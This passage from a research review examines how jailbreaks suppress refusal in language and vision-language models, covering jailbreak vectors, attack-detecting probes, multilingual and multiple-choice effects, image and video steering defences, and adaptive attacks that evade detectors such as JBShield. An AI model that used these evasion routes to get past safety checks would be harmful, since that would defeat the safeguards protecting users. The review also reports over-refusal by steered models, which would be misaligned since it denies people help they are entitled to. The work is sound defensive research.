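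The team's steering experiments are more informative. For each type of attack, the team took 20 successful examples that they hadn't used to compute the vectors, so the starting success rate was 100%. They scaled all the jailbreak vectors to the same length, then subtracted each in turn while the model processed these examples. In a separate test, they added the vectors to see whether this would cause jailbreaks.

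| Model | Highest average success after subtracting a jailbreak vector | Success after subtracting a random vector | Success after adding a jailbreak vector | Success after adding a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 13.1% | 66.2% | 34–83% | 2.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 13.9% | 56.5% | 43–89% | 18.6% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.4% | 61.3% | 27–93% | 0% |
| MPT 7B | 10.7% | 71.4% | 41–69% | 18.6% |

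Even the least effective jailbreak vector cut average attack success to about 14%. Each average covers all the attack types tested on that model, so the vectors also worked against types other than the ones they came from. The vector from optimised suffixes reduced success to zero on all three models where the team tested it. The random vector also stopped at least about a third of attacks, but sometimes only by damaging the answer. In one case, the model produced a few words of the persona's opening and then stopped.

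These results show that one correction can undo many attacks, which matters for defence, but not that all the attacks suppress the same feature. Subtracting a jailbreak vector moves the activation back towards that of a plain harmful request, which the model refuses. The test contains only harmful requests, so a correction that made the model refuse everything would also score well.

Ball and colleagues then asked whether the attacks work by making requests seem less harmful. They computed a harmfulness direction from pairs of harmful and harmless questions and measured activation along it at the end of the instruction. Successful jailbreaks lowered this activation in most of the models, most strongly in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B.

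However, the size of the drop didn't predict how often an attack succeeded. The largest drops came from two attacks that mix the request with unrelated writing tasks, and one of these succeeded on only 30% of requests to Qwen1.5 14B. A persona attack on the same model caused a smaller drop but succeeded on 97%.

This direction may not represent harmfulness, because adding it also made the models refuse harmless questions, as adding a refusal direction would. The team repeated the measurement with a direction averaged over all the instruction's tokens and reached similar conclusions, although the drops were smaller in most models. Whichever signal the direction captures, an attack's strength doesn't come from reducing it by a large amount.

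### Can a classifier recognise an unfamiliar attack?

If all jailbreaks weakened one signal in the same way, a classifier trained to detect that change in some attacks should also detect it in others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 35 attack methods, 300 harmful requests and five models. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict whether an attack would succeed from the model's activation at the last prompt token, averaged over all layers. Half the examples were successful attacks, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

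On kinds of attack seen in training, the probes were at least 70% accurate for all five models and over 80% for three. The team then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each attack. Average accuracy on the unseen attack was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. Linear and non-linear probes both transferred poorly. Probes transferred consistently better only in a Mistral model that had received no explicit safety fine-tuning.

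Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit features that don't overlap. This claim is stronger than their evidence supports, and they acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes couldn't capture. A probe learns whatever predicts success in its training data. Some attacks succeed much more often than others, so a probe could score well by detecting which attack a prompt uses. That shortcut would be useless or misleading on a new attack. Averaging over layers could also blur a signal that is clear at only a few of them.

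The two studies are compatible. If one attack hides the harm in a request and another diverts the model's attention from it, but both lower the refusal signal, then raising that signal would stop both. A probe trained on the first attack might still miss the second, because it learned to detect hidden harm.

Chua and colleagues found different combinations of harmfulness and refusal signals for role-play, persuasive rewriting and code disguise, which fits this account. Under code disguise, both signals recovered only moderately once the answer had begun, so a defence that waits for them to return during the answer would have weaker signals to detect.

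### Multiple-choice questions lower refusal too

Refusal can drop without any adversarial search, persona or argument. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a standard set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked the questions both with four options and an instruction to reply with only a letter, and as open questions. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even when Llama had refused the open version in most of ten attempts.

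In Llama, the refusal signal was weaker when questions were in multiple-choice form. At layer 11, questions that the model usually refused in open form had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The same questions in multiple-choice form scored about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Even the open questions produced a fairly weak signal compared with a reference set of harmful prompts, which scored 0.34.

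The instruction to reply with a letter mattered more than the options. When it was added, the probability that Llama's reply would open with a typical refusal word fell from about 0.5 to 0.05. Some of that drop is trivial, because the instruction makes every opening word other than a letter less likely. The low reading at layer 11 is better evidence of an effect on refusal itself, since Llama doesn't select a letter until layers 15 to 18.

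Epifantsev and colleagues also disabled the ten attention heads that most strongly promote the answer letters. The probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing, though the recovery was small. This competition can't explain the low reading at layer 11, because the disabled heads are in roughly layers 24 to 31 and later layers don't feed back into earlier ones. The format may therefore weaken the refusal signal in earlier layers and then favour a letter over a refusal in later ones. The evidence from Qwen3-8B is weaker, because the difference in readings was small and noisy and disabling heads didn't bring refusal back.

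A low refusal signal is therefore not specific to jailbreaks. This complicates comparisons between modalities, because if an image test also changes the expected form of the answer, that change alone could lower the signal.

### Refusal readings at several layers

Most of these comparisons so far use a single reading per prompt. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that readings from several layers and tokens can separate attacks that one reading would confuse. The paper re-examines JBShield, a defence that computes a "toxic" signal and a "jailbreak" signal, each at one layer, and flags a prompt only if both are high. Derya and Sunar designed suffixes for Llama-3-8B that weakened refusal and lowered the toxic signal, while the jailbreak signal stayed high for every suffix. In the main test, 53.4% of the suffixes evaded JBShield and produced a harmful answer.

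Derya and Sunar then measured cosine similarity with the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32 for each of the last five prompt tokens. At layer 18, prompts with their suffixes had values between those of ordinary harmless and harmful prompts. By layer 32, the values had moved towards those of the harmful prompts. Neither ordinary group changed in this way, so the attack had weakened the signal at layer 18 without making the prompt look harmless throughout the model.

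They built a detector from this pattern. It flags a prompt if its 15 numbers are far from both the harmless group and the harmful group, allowing for how much the numbers normally vary together. They calibrated it without any jailbreaks. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught all 164 of the new attack prompts. Attackers who knew exactly how it worked succeeded on only 7% of prompts.

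The detector caught between 58% and 100% of the prompts in each of nine other attack families, with 50 prompts tested per family. It caught every prompt in Zulu or encoded text, 88% of prompts with standard optimised suffixes, and 58% of prompts from an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request until it works.

The detector looks for anything unusual, so high detection rates don't mean that the attacks share a mechanism. It might also flag harmless questions in Zulu, since the harmless prompts used to calibrate and test it came from Alpaca, which is in English.

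The detector's poor result on rewritten prompts is also ambiguous. Derya and Sunar attribute it to the prompts' similarity to harmless ones. But the detector also passes prompts that resemble ordinary harmful requests, on the assumption that the model will refuse them. Chua and colleagues tested the same rewriting attack on the similar Llama-3.1-8B and found that the refusal signal stayed high. Some of the missed prompts may therefore have resembled requests the model refuses, even though the model didn't refuse them.

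### Refusal in other languages

Refusal directions found in English usually work in other languages, at least where the model refuses harmful requests reliably. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, removed the English direction from several models while the models processed 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. Compliance rose substantially across the languages. Directions fitted on German, Chinese or Thai also transferred, generally bringing compliance to around 90% or more.

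Translation can nevertheless act as a jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B, with its activations unchanged, complied with 1.9% of the requests in English, 25% in Japanese and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated outside English, so a model can have a refusal mechanism that works in many languages but fail to activate it.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, found a similar failure when they tested three models in 18 languages. In languages such as Turkish and Hindi, a classifier could still use the models' activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the harmful prompts often activated the English refusal direction too weakly to trigger refusal. The harmful and harmless prompts in each pair differed only in the harmful phrases, so the classifier might have detected those phrases without the model treating the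 request as harmful.

Refusal directions transfer much less well from other languages to English when the model rarely refuses in the language used to find them. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The unmodified model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian to 99%, and removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English to 93%. Removing the Bashkir direction left English compliance at 6% and didn't increase compliance in Bashkir.

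This is probably because a direction computed from prompts the model mostly answers contains little information about refusal. The English direction still had some effect in these languages. When Ivanova added it, compliance fell to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

The same problem could arise with images. The LLaVA models in *MMAligner* rarely refused unsafe requests with images, so a direction fitted on their image prompts might capture little refusal. If that direction failed on text, that would not show that refusal works differently for images and text. Fitting the direction on text and applying it to images avoids this problem, because the direction then comes from prompts that the model does refuse.

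## Does a refusal direction found in text also work on images and video?

A refusal direction fitted on text can make several models refuse harmful images and videos. But in some models it also makes them refuse most harmless images, unless researchers first correct for the way images in general shift activations. Most of the evidence comes from adding the direction to a model's activations. This evidence shows that visual inputs can trigger refusal through a direction found in text, but it doesn't show that image attacks succeed by suppressing activation along that direction.

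Earlier work had made it plausible that directions found in text would transfer to vision-language models. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took vectors for concepts such as spatial relations from text models and added them to vision-language models built on those models. Accuracy on questions about where objects are rose by up to 7.3 percentage points, so the vectors still worked after the training that added vision. *VLM-Guard* (2025) applied a similar idea to safety, using a direction from the text model to correct activations in the vision-language model. The most thorough test for refusal is by D'Incà and colleagues.

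### A first test with image descriptions

D'Incà and colleagues started with 100 harmful and 100 everyday text instructions. They kept the harmful ones that the model refused and the everyday ones that it answered, then computed the difference in means at the last prompt token.

In their first test, they asked Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma3 4B and InternVL3.5 8B to describe safe and unsafe images from a collection called ViSU. They changed the activation h at one layer to

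h′ = h + α(h · r̂)r̂

where r̂ is the text refusal direction scaled to length 1 and α sets the strength. With α = 1, this doubles the part of the activation that lies along r̂. An activation that already points towards refusal moves further towards it, and one that points away moves further away. If the model's activations distinguished unsafe images from safe ones along r̂, the rule would widen the gap.

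At the great majority of layers, the steered models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones. But the layers where steering led to the most refusals of unsafe images often led to many refusals of safe ones too, and steering Gemma3 at layer 10 made it refuse 96.4% of safe queries. Increasing α generally made the models refuse more unsafe images, but it also made them refuse more safe images and score lower on MMMU-Pro, a multi-subject exam with questions about images. Gemma3 tolerated less steering than the others, and its safety results had already worsened at α = 2.

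### Why safe images look like refusals

The rule failed because image activations point towards refusal whether or not the image is safe. D'Incà and colleagues plotted Gemma3's activations and found that safe and unsafe images both had large components along the text refusal direction. Amplifying those components therefore pushed both groups towards refusal.

They measured how well the direction distinguished unsafe images from safe ones by computing the average cosine similarity with r̂ for unsafe images minus the average for safe images. The difference was close to zero in Gemma3 and only slightly larger in the other two models.

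A behavioural experiment fits this account. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank white image to harmless questions on sensitive subjects. The image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate by about 30 percentage points. Filler text with as many tokens as the image didn't increase refusals, so the longer input was not the cause. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't measure activations, and they found no such effect in three other open models. Wei and colleagues found that a blank image made attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B more successful, so an image can make one model more cautious and another less so.

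Without steering, Gemma3 refused to describe only 18.2% of the unsafe ViSU images and Qwen3-VL only 14.2%, which is surprising if images push activations towards refusal. Much of an image's component along the text refusal direction r̂ probably reflects only the presence of an image, and this part doesn't normally lead later layers to produce a refusal. A study that directly compared raw components along r̂ for images and typed requests could therefore mistake the general effect of images for a change in refusal.

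### Re-centring the activations

To remove this general effect, D'Incà and colleagues needed images that contained no scene and nothing related to safety. They used 128 randomly coloured images. Their method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), subtracts the mean activation for these images, m, from the activation for each new input:

c = h − m

This step is called re-centring. MARS then computes the projection p = c · r̂, which is positive if the input points further towards refusal than an average coloured image does. If p is zero or negative, MARS leaves the activation alone. If p is positive, MARS changes the original activation to

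h′ = h + d r̂

Here d is the distance from c to the nearer of two centroids, which are the mean activation for the text prompts that the model refused and the mean for those it answered. D'Incà and colleagues describe d as the radius of a "trust region" that limits how far steering can go, but in their formula every step is essentially as long as the limit allows.

Suppose again that activations have only two numbers, that r̂ is (1, 0), and that the coloured images have a mean of (5, 1). A safe image at (4, 2) and an unsafe one at (7, 2) have raw projections of 4 and 7, so the first rule would push both towards refusal. Re-centring gives (−1, 1) for the safe image and (2, 1) for the unsafe one. The safe image now has a projection of −1, so MARS doesn't steer it.

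The unsafe image has a projection of 2, so MARS steers it. Suppose the text centroids are (5, 5) for refused prompts and (−3, 5) for answered ones. Their distances from (2, 1) are 5 and about 6.4, so d is 5, and MARS moves the original activation from (7, 2) to (12, 2).

The size of a positive projection hardly affects how far an image moves. An image that barely qualifies, at (0.1, 1) after re-centring, would also move by about 5. The method therefore distinguishes safe from unsafe images almost entirely by testing whether p is positive. The step can also overshoot, as it does for the unsafe image, which ends at (7, 1) after re-centring, further along the refusal direction than the average refused text prompt.

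*Steering to Say No* (2026) raises the more general concern that steering text activations in the language model can dominate the combined representation, so that the model makes too little use of what the image shows. In MARS, the image affects whether the steering step happens and how large it is, but its direction comes entirely from text.

D'Incà and colleagues also needed to choose a layer without using harmful images. They favoured layers where directions fitted on two different sets of text prompts agreed, where harmful and harmless prompts were easy to separate, and where harmless prompts fell clearly on the side of being answered. They chose layers between 22 and 26, depending on the model.

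### Results on images and video

D'Incà and colleagues tested MARS on five models and five main benchmarks. They used ViSU to measure refusal of safe and unsafe images, HADES to test image jailbreaks, Video-SafetyBench to test video jailbreaks, and the exams MMMU and MMMU-Pro to measure general ability. The table gives percentages before and after steering.

| Model | Refusal of safe images | Refusal of unsafe images | Refusal of video jailbreaks | Accuracy on MMMU-Pro |
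|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 4B | 0.1 → 1.3 | 18.2 → 43.3 | not tested | 26.5 → 26.6 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 68.1 | 28.8 → 69.2 | 34.8 → 34.8 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5 → 10.3 | 11.2 → 70.4 | 4.7 → 11.9 | 36.5 → 36.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 → 2.2 | 14.2 → 78.5 | 28.8 → 88.2 | 39.3 → 39.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 → 0.6 | 22.9 → 51.1 | 26.2 → 78.2 | 35.6 → 24.5 |

All five models refused many more unsafe images, while refusals of safe images rose much less. This difference is the best evidence that the text direction responds to something about harm in images. Some models needed re-centring to show it. Without re-centring, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images and InternVL3.5 refused 63.9%. Re-centring with eight coloured images worked nearly as well as with 128, which suggests that the general effect of an image is fairly consistent.

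The largest gain on video was 59.4 percentage points, for Qwen3-VL. D'Incà and colleagues used questions from *Video-SafetyBench* (2025), which pairs each video with a harmful question and a harmless-sounding one. They chose the harmless-sounding questions, which make the test demanding because the harm is mostly in the video and the text alone gives the models little reason to refuse. Across 24 models, these questions had a 28.1% higher attack success rate than the harmful ones.

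But they didn't report how often the steered models refused questions about safe videos, so some of the gain could come from the models refusing more questions of every kind. In one of their examples, a user asks Qwen3-VL how to organise an activity showing public opposition to a political candidate. The unsteered model just gives advice on planning a lawful demonstration. The steered model first refuses to help with illegal or harmful activities, then explains how to hold a peaceful protest.

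That example also shows a weakness in the measurements. The team counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a list, such as "I can't help", whatever came next. On HADES, steered InternVL3.5 refused 88.3% of the time by this count, but a separate safety classifier rated only 79.8% of its answers safe. So at least 8.5% of the answers contained a refusal phrase but were still rated unsafe.

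Success on images doesn't guarantee success on video. After steering with MARS, InternVL3.5 refused 70.4% of unsafe images but only 11.9% of video jailbreaks, though D'Incà and colleagues point out that the video figure was 2.5 times its original rate. The model could refuse more of these videos, because SASA, a defence trained on multimodal safety data, raised its rate to 76.9%. On Qwen3-VL, MARS did better than SASA, with a refusal rate of 88.2% compared with 40.3%.

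HADES pairs text prompts with unsafe images that contain written cues. When the prompts were openly harmful, the five unsteered models refused between 76.6% and 96.5% of them. When D'Incà and colleagues replaced the prompts with a neutral request to explain how to perform the activity shown, refusal fell to between 16.7% and 65.3%. The images were the same, so much of the attack's success came from the milder wording. Steering with MARS raised refusal of the neutral version to between 59.2% and 99.5%. MARS can therefore make a model refuse when the text gives little sign of harm, but this doesn't show that the images had suppressed refusal.

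MARS barely affected exam scores in four models, but in Qwen3.5 it reduced accuracy from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU and from 35.6% to 24.5% on MMMU-Pro. These are large losses, though D'Incà and colleagues describe the problem as "modest over-refusal". The test with safe images did not reveal them, since Qwen3.5 refused to describe only 0.6% of the images. Describing ordinary pictures may be too easy a task to show whether a defence interferes with harmless work. AdaSteer, which also derives its steering from text, raised Qwen3.5's refusal of video jailbreaks to 67.8% and its MMMU-Pro accuracy to 41.0%, so using text directions does not necessarily reduce accuracy.

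Transfer also worked to some extent in LLaVA-1.5 13B, which refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text instructions. The direction fitted on those 33 refusals raised the refusal rate from almost zero by 28.1 percentage points on ViSU and 32.1 on HADES. Discarding the harmful prompts that the model answered may have helped, since they would have diluted the direction. D'Incà and colleagues acknowledge that MARS may do worse if the backbone has little or no refusal direction, that subtracting a mean may not fully correct for the effect of images, and that some refusals of safe inputs remain.

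### Could another direction have done the same?

D'Incà and colleagues don't report a comparison with random directions. Unsafe images may already be closer to triggering refusal than safe ones, in which case a large push in almost any direction might make the model refuse more of them. A fair control would use the same test to decide when to steer, but take steps of the same length in a random direction.

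Two other studies make this explanation less likely, though neither tests it in MARS. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards refusing questions that an image couldn't answer. In the two conditions with controls, their refusal direction raised refusal by 4.9 to 11.9 percentage points more than a random direction or one computed from shuffled labels did. But they fitted this direction on image questions, not harmful text, so the result shows only that the effect of refusal steering can depend on the direction used.

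In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether emotion vectors transfer from text to images. They computed vectors for six emotions from written stories and from pictures, then added them while models processed images of faces. The text vectors changed how the models interpreted the faces about as much as the image vectors did, even though the text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31. Random vectors had almost no effect. Two of the three models were Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which D'Incà and colleagues also used.

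Steering vectors also transfer between modalities for concepts other than refusal, and in models that generate images. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) studied models that generate both text and images with the same weights. In one of them, UniAR, vectors computed from text had on average 84% of the effect of vectors computed from images when used to steer image generation at the middle layers. Transfer worked well for emotion and age but mostly failed for left and right. Refusal may not transfer in models of this general kind. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) reports finding no refusal direction from image inputs in Chameleon, a model trained on mixed text and image tokens.

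### What happens when text features are removed?

Adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse even if nothing had suppressed that direction. For example, it made Gemma 7B refuse a harmless question about yoga. Similarly, a model could answer a question about a harmful video because it never connected the question's harmless-sounding words to what the video shows. Adding the refusal direction would still make it refuse.

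Removing a direction is a better test of what a model normally relies on. Foo and Lee removed a text direction while a model processed speech, but D'Incà and colleagues report no equivalent experiment on images. The closest experiment is in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who studied individual neurons instead of a direction. To find neurons that affect refusal of harmful text, they replaced each candidate's activation with its average on safe text queries and checked whether the model became less likely to begin a refusal. They found 48 to 130 such neurons in each of ten models.

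They then silenced these neurons in the same way while the models processed harmful images with a neutral question. Refusal fell by about 20 percentage points on average, from 89.2% to 74.7% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 93.4% to 60.7% in Qwen3.5-9B. Refusal of harmful images therefore depends partly on neurons that also support refusal of text. Most of the image refusals remained, though, and the drop was smaller than the average drop of 43 percentage points for openly harmful text.

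The rest of image refusal was harder to locate. When Li and colleagues searched with image prompts, they found at most nine neurons per model, and silencing these had no consistent effect on refusal of new images. In Qwen2.5-VL, they also removed 50 directions fitted on images, which cut refusal by 53 percentage points, compared with 25 points for 50 random directions.

They conclude that refusal of images is spread over at least 50 directions, while refusal of text is concentrated in about five. The evidence that five directions are enough for text is weak. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing five text directions at the most effective layer lowered the refusal rate by only 5 percentage points, and removing 100 lowered it by 7. Five directions may account for most of the reduction this method could achieve, but they don't account for most of the model's refusals of text.

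Words inside images may also explain some of the transfer. When the accompanying question was neutral, InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of harmful pictures but 89.2% of images that spelled out the harmful request. Li and colleagues suggest that the model reads the words and then uses the mechanism it has for text. This could also explain some of MARS's success on HADES, whose images contain written cues.

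MARS acts only when the re-centred projection is positive, and its models generated answers without random sampling, so an answer could change only if MARS had acted. In Qwen3-VL, at least 59.4% of the answers to video jailbreaks changed to refusals, so at least that share of the jailbreaks must have had a positive projection. Most of these attacks had therefore left some activation along the text refusal direction, although the unsteered model still answered them.

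That remaining activation could represent harm, a tendency to refuse, or both. It could also be lower than without the attack. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same harmful request with and without the attack image and measure the activation for harm and refusal separately.

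## Do image attacks hide the harm or block the refusal?

Adding an image to an openly harmful request seems mainly to block refusal. When the harmful words appear only in the image, the model may also fail to detect the harm. The two main studies of this question reached opposite conclusions, partly because they tested these different kinds of input. They also gave different names to what may be much the same change in activations, and neither measured activation along separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

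### A shift towards "safe"

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* that images make a model underestimate harm. They studied the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. To isolate the effect of modality, they took prompts with related images and made text versions with the same meaning by replacing each image with a caption written by a vision-language model. For example, a request to make the product in a picture became the same request with a description of the product.

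They then trained linear classifiers to separate safe inputs from unsafe ones using the last token's activation. Classifiers trained and tested on captions were about 90% accurate in the middle layers, but those trained and tested on images reached only about 65%. When applied to images, the caption-trained classifiers labelled about 95% of the safe inputs as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones.

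To measure how far images move activations towards "safe", the team defined a safety direction from the captioned inputs:

s = mean activation for safe inputs − mean activation for unsafe inputs

They defined the shift caused by an image as

m = h(prompt with image) − h(prompt with caption)

The average shift had a cosine similarity with the safety direction above 0.7 for unsafe inputs that got past the model's refusal and below 0.2 for those the model refused. Adding a blank image to harmful text also moved activations towards "safe", so part of the shift comes from the presence of an image rather than its content.

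Their defence, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the shift that lies along s:

h′ = h − [(m · s) / (s · s)] s

The rest of the shift, which should carry the visual information, stays in place. To compute m for a new input, the model has to caption the image and then process the captioned version.

Zou and colleagues tested ShiftDC on MM-SafetyBench, which presents harmful requests through pictures, written words or both. For requests using both, ShiftDC lowered the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 70.5% to 43.6%. The rate for text-only versions was 49.2%, so the correction roughly restored the safety the model had without images. On FigStep, which puts harmful instructions into images of text, the rate fell from 62.4% to 8.5%. Scores on general visual tasks barely changed. However, the team counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so these rates may include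 vague or harmless answers.

They also had each model classify inputs as safe or unsafe. The models were less accurate with images than with text, and ShiftDC raised their accuracy to about the text level. The share of harmless inputs that the models wrongly called unsafe rose by at most 1.6 percentage points, so ShiftDC didn't simply make them call everything unsafe. This is the team's best evidence that images affect recognition of harm.

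The evidence from the safety direction is more ambiguous. This direction is almost the reverse of Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of a text prompt track refusal more than harmfulness. A shift along s could therefore mean that the model represents the request as less harmful, that its refusal signal is weaker, or both.

### Recognised but not refused

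Wei and colleagues also studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, along with ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B, but they kept the harmful words in the text. On HADES, adding a blank image raised jailbreak success in LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13%. This is one reason to doubt that images hide the harm, because the text still contained all the information the model needed to recognise it.

The study compared 3,000 harmless inputs with 7,290 openly harmful ones from HADES and MM-SafetyBench, and sorted the harmful inputs by whether the model refused them. It then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The first direction separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, including those the model had answered. The second separated refused inputs from answered ones. In the middle and deep layers, linear classifiers could tell the three groups apart almost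 perfectly.

If images simply made harmful requests look safe, the answered requests should have fallen among the harmless inputs. Instead, they formed their own group, which is evidence against this explanation, but weaker than it first appears. The harmful prompts contained harmful words and came from different datasets than the harmless prompts, so a classifier could separate them by vocabulary or style. The separation between refused and answered requests is also to be expected, because the team measured the activation from which the model begins its answer.

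Wei and colleagues also found safety warnings in a substantial share of the harmful answers. One answer gives instructions for hacking into a device, followed by a warning that hacking is illegal. A model that produces such a warning has detected the harm at some point. But the team identified warnings by searching for a list of set phrases that includes "please note that" and "it is essential to" as well as "illegal" and "unethical". In the hacking example, "it is essential to" first appears in advice on avoiding detection.

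Chua and colleagues found that in some text jailbreaks, the harmfulness signal was weak at the end of the prompt but strong once the answer had begun. So even a real warning in the answer's last sentence doesn't show that the model detected the harm before it started to comply, and it may not show why the model didn't refuse.

### The jailbreak direction

The stronger evidence for blocked refusal comes from changing the activations. At each layer, Wei and colleagues took the centroid of the harmful inputs that the model answered and the centroid of those that it refused. They defined the jailbreak direction as

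d = (μ_answered − μ_refused) / ‖μ_answered − μ_refused‖

where the denominator scales the vector to length 1. They then measured how much of Δh, the shift caused by adding the image to the same text, lies along it:

j = Δh · d

A positive j means the image moved the activation away from the refused group and towards the answered one. Dividing j by the length of Δh gives the cosine similarity between the shift and the jailbreak direction, which can be compared across layers.

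A single direction, d, fitted on HADES described three kinds of attack: openly harmful text paired with an image, harmless-sounding text paired with an image that conveyed the harm, and transformed or pixel-optimised images. In the middle and deep layers of every model, successful attacks of each kind shifted further along d than unsuccessful ones. The cosine similarity was typically above 0.3 for successful attacks and below 0.1 for harmless inputs.

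The direction also changed little when the team fitted it to different data. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, they fitted nine directions using three datasets and three types of image, and every pair had a cosine similarity above 0.7 at layer 19. A direction fitted on one of the five harm categories in HADES worked nearly as well on the other four, so it doesn't just represent one topic.

They also tested whether the content of the image matters. They added random noise to pictures from HADES at four levels, from 25% noise to pure noise. Clearer harmful pictures produced larger shifts along d and higher attack success rates. When they ranked five pictures for the same request by how closely each matched the text, the closer matches produced larger shifts and more successful attacks.

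This seems to conflict with the idea that images hide harm, because a clearer picture of a harmful activity should make the harm easier to recognise. A relevant picture might instead lead the model to discuss it, which would compete with refusing. Li and colleagues found tentative evidence for this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model refused 90.7% of openly harmful requests with text alone, but 76.9% with a harmful image. In about half of the cases where the image changed a refusal into compliance, the model referred to the image before complying.

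To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Wei and colleagues removed the part of the shift along d while LLaVA-1.5-7B processed HADES attacks that combined pictures and written words. The attack success rate fell from 84.9% to 12.4%. Removing an equally large component along a random direction left it at 84.2%. They also added a typical jailbreak shift to harmful inputs that the model had refused, which turned 67.7% to 80.1% of the refusals into harmful answers, depending on the strength of the added shift. A random direction turned at most 1.6%.

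This experiment is close to a test of mediation because it keeps the attack and removes only one component of the image's effect. It shows that these image attacks work largely through a direction that controls refusal in LLaVA-1.5-7B. But the team fitted that direction on inputs with images and didn't compare it with a refusal direction found in text, so the two may differ. The experiment also doesn't establish whether the model recognised the harm. The model may have answered the requests it represented as less harmful, in which case d would partly measure harmfulness.

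### Comparing the two corrections

Wei and colleagues turned this intervention into a defence called JRS-Rem. When the cosine similarity between an image's shift and the jailbreak direction exceeds 0.2, the defence changes the last-token activation to

h′ = h − j d

It does this at each layer where the shift exceeds the threshold, just before the model generates the first word of its answer. The team estimated d from only 50 answered and 50 refused examples, which they left out of the evaluation. The table shows their attack success rates (%) for LLaVA-1.5-7B on images that combine a picture with written words. AdaShield, included for comparison, adds a safety instruction to the prompt.

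| Defence | HADES, openly harmful text | HADES, harmless-sounding text | MM-SafetyBench, openly harmful text | MM-SafetyBench, harmless-sounding text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 67.0 | 81.4 | 67.2 |
| AdaShield | 29.0 | 35.2 | 35.3 | 45.8 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9 | 60.4 | 45.7 | 38.3 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4 | 35.3 | 11.7 | 19.1 |

ShiftDC did not do relatively better when the text sounded harmless, even though it should have if it corrected hidden harm and JRS-Rem corrected blocked refusal. It removed about 43% of successful attacks on MM-SafetyBench whether or not the text sounded harmless, but only 10% to 14% on HADES. The dataset mattered much more than the wording, probably because Wei and colleagues computed ShiftDC's safety direction from MM-SafetyBench. Their comparison may therefore understate what ShiftDC could do with a better-matched direction.

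JRS-Rem was less effective on LLaVA-1.5-7B against attacks whose text sounded harmless, which might mean that some of them worked by hiding the harm. But on InternVL-Chat-19B, it lowered the success rate of these attacks on HADES from 67.7% to 3.6%.

That large drop is puzzling. When the text is harmless, JRS-Rem moves the activation back towards that of a harmless request without an image, which the model would have little reason to refuse on safety grounds. Some of the drop could come from vague answers, or from the model saying it doesn't know which activity the user means. The team labelled an answer as a jailbreak only if at least two of three judging methods rated it harmful, and counted everything else as a refusal. A lower attack success rate therefore doesn't always mean the model recognised the harm and refused.

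JRS-Rem barely reduced performance on ordinary visual tasks. LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores were unchanged on two general tests and fell by 0.5 points on a third. A cruder defence, which subtracts the whole shift caused by a blank image, cut the model's score on one of those tests from 1,754.9 to 679.8. Removing only the jailbreak component seems to preserve much more of the image information the model uses.

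The team also used full knowledge of the defence to optimise an image patch against it. The patch succeeded on at most 14% of 100 requests, compared with 12% for a patch optimised without regard to the defence. In *STEERPROBE*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that other steering defences weaken when attackers reword requests but keep the intent, with the average rate of harmful answers rising from 7.43% to 18.36%.

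### How much of the dispute comes from the data?

The two teams disagree most directly about whether activations still separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. Zou and colleagues found that image inputs were hard to separate, while Wei and colleagues found almost perfect separation. Both teams studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement, but the wording of the requests probably can.

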